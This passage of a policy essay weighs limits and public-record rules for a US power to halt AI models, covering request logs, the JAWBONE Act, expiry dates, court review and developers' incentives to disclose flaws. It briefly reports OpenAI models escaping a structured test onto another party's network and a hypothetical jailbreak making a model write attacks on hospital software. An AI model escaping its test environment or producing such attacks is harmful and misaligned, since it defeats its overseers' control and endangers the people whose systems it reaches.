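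Misuse is a risk even without the bill, though, because officials can already use export law as they did in June. A statute with a defined trigger and a route to court could make misuse harder, but only if officials had to use it. The AI Kill Switch Act would leave export controls in place, so an official with a weak case could choose whichever law had the weaker requirements.

Thierer also fears a "false baseline of safety", in which developers do what the government requires and stop competing to do more. This is plausible for developers whose customers cannot judge safety and take legal compliance as proof of it. It is less plausible after an incident like the one in July, when customers could see the damage. Comparing what developers spend on safety beyond the legal minimum before and after a halt law would help show whether he is right.

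Reason compares the bill with the years of approvals and paperwork that it blames for America's lack of a commercial drone industry. The comparison fits a licensing system better than an emergency power, because the bill would let developers release models without prior approval. The comparison would be more apt if officials used the threat of a halt to demand approval before every release, which is roughly what some people in the industry thought had happened after June.

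The Hugging Face break-in cannot have inspired the bill's text, although the article also reports concerns that the bill was a hasty reaction to it. The sponsor's draft is dated 13 July, the week before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The break-in may still have exposed a gap in the bill, which excludes incidents that occur during structured testing. OpenAI's models were in a test when they escaped, so a lawyer for the company could argue that the attack was part of the test. The government could answer that the test ended when the models reached someone else's network.

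## What limits and public record would an AI halt power need?

In June 2026, officials asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and the company agreed without a formal order. A law that regulated only formal halt orders would not have applied to that request. If an AI halt power works mainly as a threat, most of its effects will come from requests like this one. Limiting only orders could even make matters worse, because officials would have more reason to make informal requests if orders took more work to issue.

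Congress may soon have to decide what limits to put on an AI halt power. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November and that a business leaders' group has called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

### A log of requests

Officials could be required to record every request to pause, delay or restrict a model. The closest existing proposal addresses jawboning, which is official pressure on a private party through informal requests or threats rather than formal legal action. The U.S. Senate's *JAWBONE Act* (2026), sponsored by Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Ron Wyden, would make federal agencies log what they say to broadcasters, online platforms and AI developers about the content these companies carry or generate. Agencies would send new entries to a central portal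 at least every 120 days, and the White House science office would then publish summaries identifying any requests for changes. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 10 in September, according to Roll Call's *Push to restrict ‘jawboning’ advanced by Senate Commerce panel* (2026).

As introduced, the bill would not cover many requests to halt AI models. It concerns expression, so it might cover a request to take a chatbot offline but probably not one to stop a training run. It also exempts classified material and lawful steps to enforce federal law, and in June officials could have said their calls to Anthropic were a step in enforcing export law. Even if the bill had covered those calls, an agency could have kept them out of the portal until 10 October, more than three months after the Commerce Department lifted its order.

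In the Knight Institute's *Toward a Jawboning Transparency Act* (2023), the policy analyst Will Duffield drafted a faster system for requests about social media users. An official would report a request by the end of the next business day, and the government would publish it by the end of the business day after that. Officials who failed to report could lose their jobs or pay up to $10,000. The draft also covers requests officials make through someone else. An AI log would need the same rule, because officials could ask a cloud provider to pressure a developer, much as the CPSC asked shops to drop Maxfield & Oberton's magnets.

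Duffield based his draft on a Cato Institute (2023) paper by Andrew Grossman and Kristin Shapiro, who argue that a disclosure rule does not need a precise definition of improper pressure and can safely cover too much. Such a broad rule would work less well for AI safety, because CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, works with developers regularly, and a log of every conversation would bury the important ones. Limiting the log to requests for a specific action would help, though officials could then resort to hints. If developers kept their own lists of requests, an inspector general could compare them with the official log and ask about any gaps.

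### Published reasons and terms

A log records that officials made a request, but the public also needs their reasons to judge whether it was justified. If the two sides make a deal, outsiders need to know its terms to tell whether either has broken it. A Cato Institute article criticizes the agreements AI companies have made with the government for setting no clear threshold for a breach.

Publishing everything at once would be dangerous if officials ordered a halt because of a jailbreak that others could copy. Under the JAWBONE Act, officials could remove details that freedom-of-information law protects, but they would have to name the exemption and restore the text once the exemption no longer applied. For a jailbreak, they could announce the type of hazard immediately and publish the technique after the developer had fixed the flaw. Officials might withhold too much, so an independent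 reviewer would need to check the deletions.

The government could publish the number of requests even when the details must stay secret. Google's David Drummond argued for this in *Asking the U.S. government to allow Google to publish more* (2013), writing that publishing general figures for national security letters, which are secret demands for customer records, had caused no harm. Google had an interest in saying so, because it wanted permission to publish more. Figures for AI would also reveal more than figures for these letters, because there are few large developers and people would notice which model had disappeared.

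### A deadline for acting on a refusal

Officials can leave a refused request unresolved for years, as the FDA did with the ear-candle companies. A halt statute could instead require them to issue an order or withdraw the request within a fixed time. The EPA has a similar policy of issuing an order whenever Superfund talks fail. A deadline would make bluffing harder, because if a developer refused a request that officials were unwilling to enforce, they would soon have to withdraw it.

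A deadline might force officials to decide before they had enough evidence. Some would drop a request about a real hazard, and others would issue a weak order to avoid appearing to back down. The law could allow one extension if officials gave written reasons. It would also need to stop them from withdrawing a request and repeating it the next day without new evidence.

### Findings, triggers and expiry dates

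The Atlantic Council article on the June halt proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before suspending a public model. The finding would go to the commerce and intelligence committees of both chambers within 48 hours, and the suspension order would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed it with new evidence. The article also calls for published criteria to distinguish a flaw the developer can patch from a national-security emergency. The criteria would specify how much notice a company gets and how it can appeal.

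These rules would have forced officials to explain the June order to Congress almost immediately. But officials could not find ongoing harm from a hazard that had not yet hurt anyone, even if an attack was hours away. A test of "imminent or ongoing" harm would avoid this problem but give officials more room to speculate.

A separate Cato Institute article makes the case for limits on state governors, whose emergency powers often come from laws written for floods, fires and enemy attacks. Some of these laws let a governor suspend regulations or take private property after almost any "man-made" disaster. The article calls for:

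- an objective trigger, such as a finding by technical experts independent of the company involved
- an end to the emergency within about 14 days unless the legislature approves it
- a fixed expiry date, with a new vote and new evidence for each renewal
- a list of the powers a governor may use in an AI emergency, leaving out the most sweeping ones

The author wants legislators to set the limits and public record for an AI halt power before an emergency. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Michigan and Pennsylvania restricted their governors' emergency powers only after the governors had used them. Michigan's highest court struck down a 1945 law that had let the governor extend emergencies indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days.

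If Congress had copied the 14-day rule, the June order would have lapsed four days before the department lifted it, unless Congress had voted to keep it. Congress rarely moves that fast. Eleven AI bills cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). An order might therefore lapse because Congress was busy, even though the hazard remained. Under the Atlantic Council's 30-day limit, officials could renew an order themselves, which avoids this problem but is a weaker check on them.

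Expiry dates also affect bargaining. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects an order without a time limit to cost it $600 million, sees a 30% chance of one, and expects refusing a voluntary remedy to cost it $50 million in other ways. It would accept a remedy costing up to $230 million. If a 30-day limit halved the cost of an order, it would accept only $140 million. But officials may be more willing to issue a temporary order. If this doubled the chance of an order, the limit would not weaken the threat.

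### Court review

A written finding would give a judge something to review, but the dispute may be over before the judge can rule, as probably happened with the June order. Congress could tell the courts to decide such cases even after the government lifts an order, so that the next developer knows what evidence officials need.

Informal requests are harder to challenge. The JAWBONE Act would let people sue over coercion aimed at changing what an AI system generates, and officials would have to prove that an exception applied. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that someone could sue an Energy Department employee for asking a company to stop its model from explaining how to enrich uranium. Roll Call reports that Cruz disagreed with her reading. Cantwell's amendment to remove the AI provisions and the portal failed by 15 votes to 13.

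The bill addresses some of her concern. It forbids coercion but allows some requests, and the government would defend the employee and normally pay any damages. But coercion includes implying that something unfavourable might happen, and a company may think any request from an official with power over it implies this. A halt statute that authorised requests about defined hazards would probably help, since the bill exempts lawful enforcement of federal law.

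### Smaller sanctions

Ayres and Braithwaite's case for milder sanctions applies to AI too. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could first limit access to a model, cut the computing power behind it or disable one capability, according to Anadolu Agency. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, which would help anyone reviewing the decision later.

Smaller sanctions also make it easier for officials to act carelessly. Users might notice that a model had become slower without knowing that the government had ordered the slowdown. The log and the duty to give reasons should therefore apply to small sanctions too.

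Officials also need a penalty other than a halt for developers that hide incidents. A discussion draft released in June would have required the largest developers to report critical incidents and undergo outside audits, with fines of up to $1 million a day (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

### An independent observer

The Atlantic Council article proposes putting CAISI in charge of safety reviews and letting the export-control bureau restrict a model only on CAISI's written finding. That would separate technical judgement from enforcement. But CAISI is underfunded and has no confirmed director. It also belongs to the same department as the bureau, so a Secretary who wanted a model restricted could pressure both.

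Private testers would be more independent of the department. *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing by a "qualified third party" two days before the June halt. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill on the most powerful models, would also have independent organisations review developers. However, these testers would examine the models rather than the conduct of officials.

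An inspector general with a security clearance could join calls between officials and a developer, or at least read the messages soon afterwards. At Davis-Besse, the NRC's inspector general had to reconstruct a decision from poor records. An observer could leak information or grow too close to one side, but wouldn't slow the talks much if neither side needed the observer's consent. Public-interest groups could examine the record once it was safe to release.

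The table shows how each safeguard would have applied to two real cases in June and to a refused request that officials quietly drop.

| Safeguard | Order to Anthropic | Request that OpenAI accepted | Refused request that officials drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log of requests | Records the calls before the order | Records the request | Records the request and refusal |
| Published reasons and terms | Explains the order and the deal that ended it | Explains the limited release | Explains why officials dropped it |
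| Deadline | Little effect, since the order came within hours | No effect | Forces a decision |
| Finding sent to Congress | Applies | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| 30-day expiry | No effect, since the order lasted 18 days | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Court review of orders | Applies, if the court can still rule | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Smaller sanctions | Might have left most of the model running | Could make an order seem more likely | Might give officials an alternative to dropping it |
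| Independent observer | Sees the talks | Sees the talks | Sees the talks |

### Would developers disclose less?

A developer that reports a dangerous flaw may be giving officials the evidence they need to halt its model. The Atlantic Council article warns that companies may stop sharing information for this reason. The worry is greater if the same official both receives the reports and threatens the companies. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who has threatened uncooperative companies with export controls, is also responsible for how laboratories report incidents, as a vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Force (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*).

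Suppose a developer finds a flaw and thinks reporting it would bring a 20% chance of a halt costing $500 million. The expected cost of reporting is $100 million. If there is a 10% chance that someone else will discover the flaw, the developer saves money by staying silent unless getting caught would cost it at least $1 billion. A fine of $1 million a day would take nearly three years to reach that amount. If the law reduced the chance of a halt after a prompt report to 5%, a penalty of $250 million would be enough.

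Lawmakers could do this by directing officials to prefer a lighter sanction when a developer reports a flaw promptly and helps to fix it. Complete immunity would go too far, as the FAA's leniency towards Southwest Airlines showed. Officials would also need to keep the power to halt a model that remained dangerous, so some developers would still have a reason not to report flaws.

The Atlantic Council's remedy is for the government to choose which models to review regardless of what companies volunteer. If every model above a certain capability went through the same tests, a developer would gain less by hiding a flaw. This would work best for flaws that outsiders can reproduce, and less well for an incident inside a laboratory, where the developer holds the logs.

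Developers also stay silent for reasons other than fear of a halt. OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident in May under European rules, at a time when the American government had never halted a model. Removing the threat would therefore not guarantee disclosure. Researchers could measure the threat's effect by comparing how often and how fully developers report incidents before and after a halt, if the reporting rules stayed the same.

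### Would publicity slow companies down?

If the government published every request, a company that would once have agreed quietly might insist on a formal order, because an order would show customers and shareholders that it had no choice. The resulting delay would depend on how quickly officials could issue the order. Stan reports Michael as saying that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw its model. At that speed, insisting on an order does little harm. The delay would be longer if officials first had to wait days for an independent technical finding.

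A statute could avoid delay by allowing a provisional order for perhaps 72 hours on a signed summary of the evidence, with the full finding to follow. Under the limits proposed in the Cato article on governors, a governor could likewise still act in the first hours of a real crisis.

The government could publish refused requests within days but wait 30 days to publish accepted ones. Companies would still have some reason to agree, and the delay would put few people at risk because the company would already have dealt with the hazard. But an official with a grudge could use quick publication to embarrass a company that had good reasons to refuse. Printing the company's reply beside the request, as the CPSC did with Peloton, would reduce that risk.

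Publicity may also make officials too cautious. Another Cato Institute article warns that a strict ban on jawboning could discourage agencies from giving companies useful information in an emergency, while generous exceptions would let officials disguise pressure as information. For AI models, the rules could let officials share warnings without logging them but require them to log anything they ask a developer to do.

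### One request, hour by hour

Suppose outside researchers tell CAISI on Tuesday morning that a trick makes a popular AI model write working attacks on hospital software. CAISI confirms this, and at noon an official asks the developer to suspend the model. Suppose also that the law includes the safeguards above, with an eight-hour deadline, Duffield's timetable for the log and a test of imminent or ongoing harm.

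| Time after the call | What happens | What goes on record | Who learns of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 hours | An official requests the suspension by telephone | The caller, the time, the request and any threat | The developer |
| 1 hour | The official sends the request in writing | CAISI's evidence | The developer and the inspector general |
| 3 hours | The developer offers to block the trick instead | The offer | Officials and the inspector general |
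| 6 hours | CAISI finds that the trick still works in three of ten attempts | The test results | The developer, officials and the inspector general |
| 8 hours | The government orders the suspension | The order and a written finding | The developer's users |
| 29 hours (Wednesday, 5 p.m.) | The official's report on the request is due | The log entry | The office that runs the log |
| 53 hours (Thursday, 5 p.m.) | The government publishes the log entry | The hazard, the offer and why it was not enough, but not the trick | The public |
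| 56 hours | The finding is due in Congress | The full technical evidence | The commerce and intelligence committees |
| 30 days after the order | The order ends unless officials renew it | Any new evidence | The developer and the public |

If the developer had agreed to the suspension after three hours, there would have been no order and no finding for Congress. The public would have read about the request 30 days later, although users would already have noticed that the model was gone. If officials had decided that blocking the trick was enough, the log would have shown that they had asked for more than they needed. If they had lost interest, the request would have lapsed at 8 p.m., leaving a record of the refusal.

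Anthropic says the June order came less than four and a half hours after the government's first call, so these rules would have been slower. If attacks on hospitals had already begun, eight hours would be too long to wait, and officials would need to issue a provisional order first.
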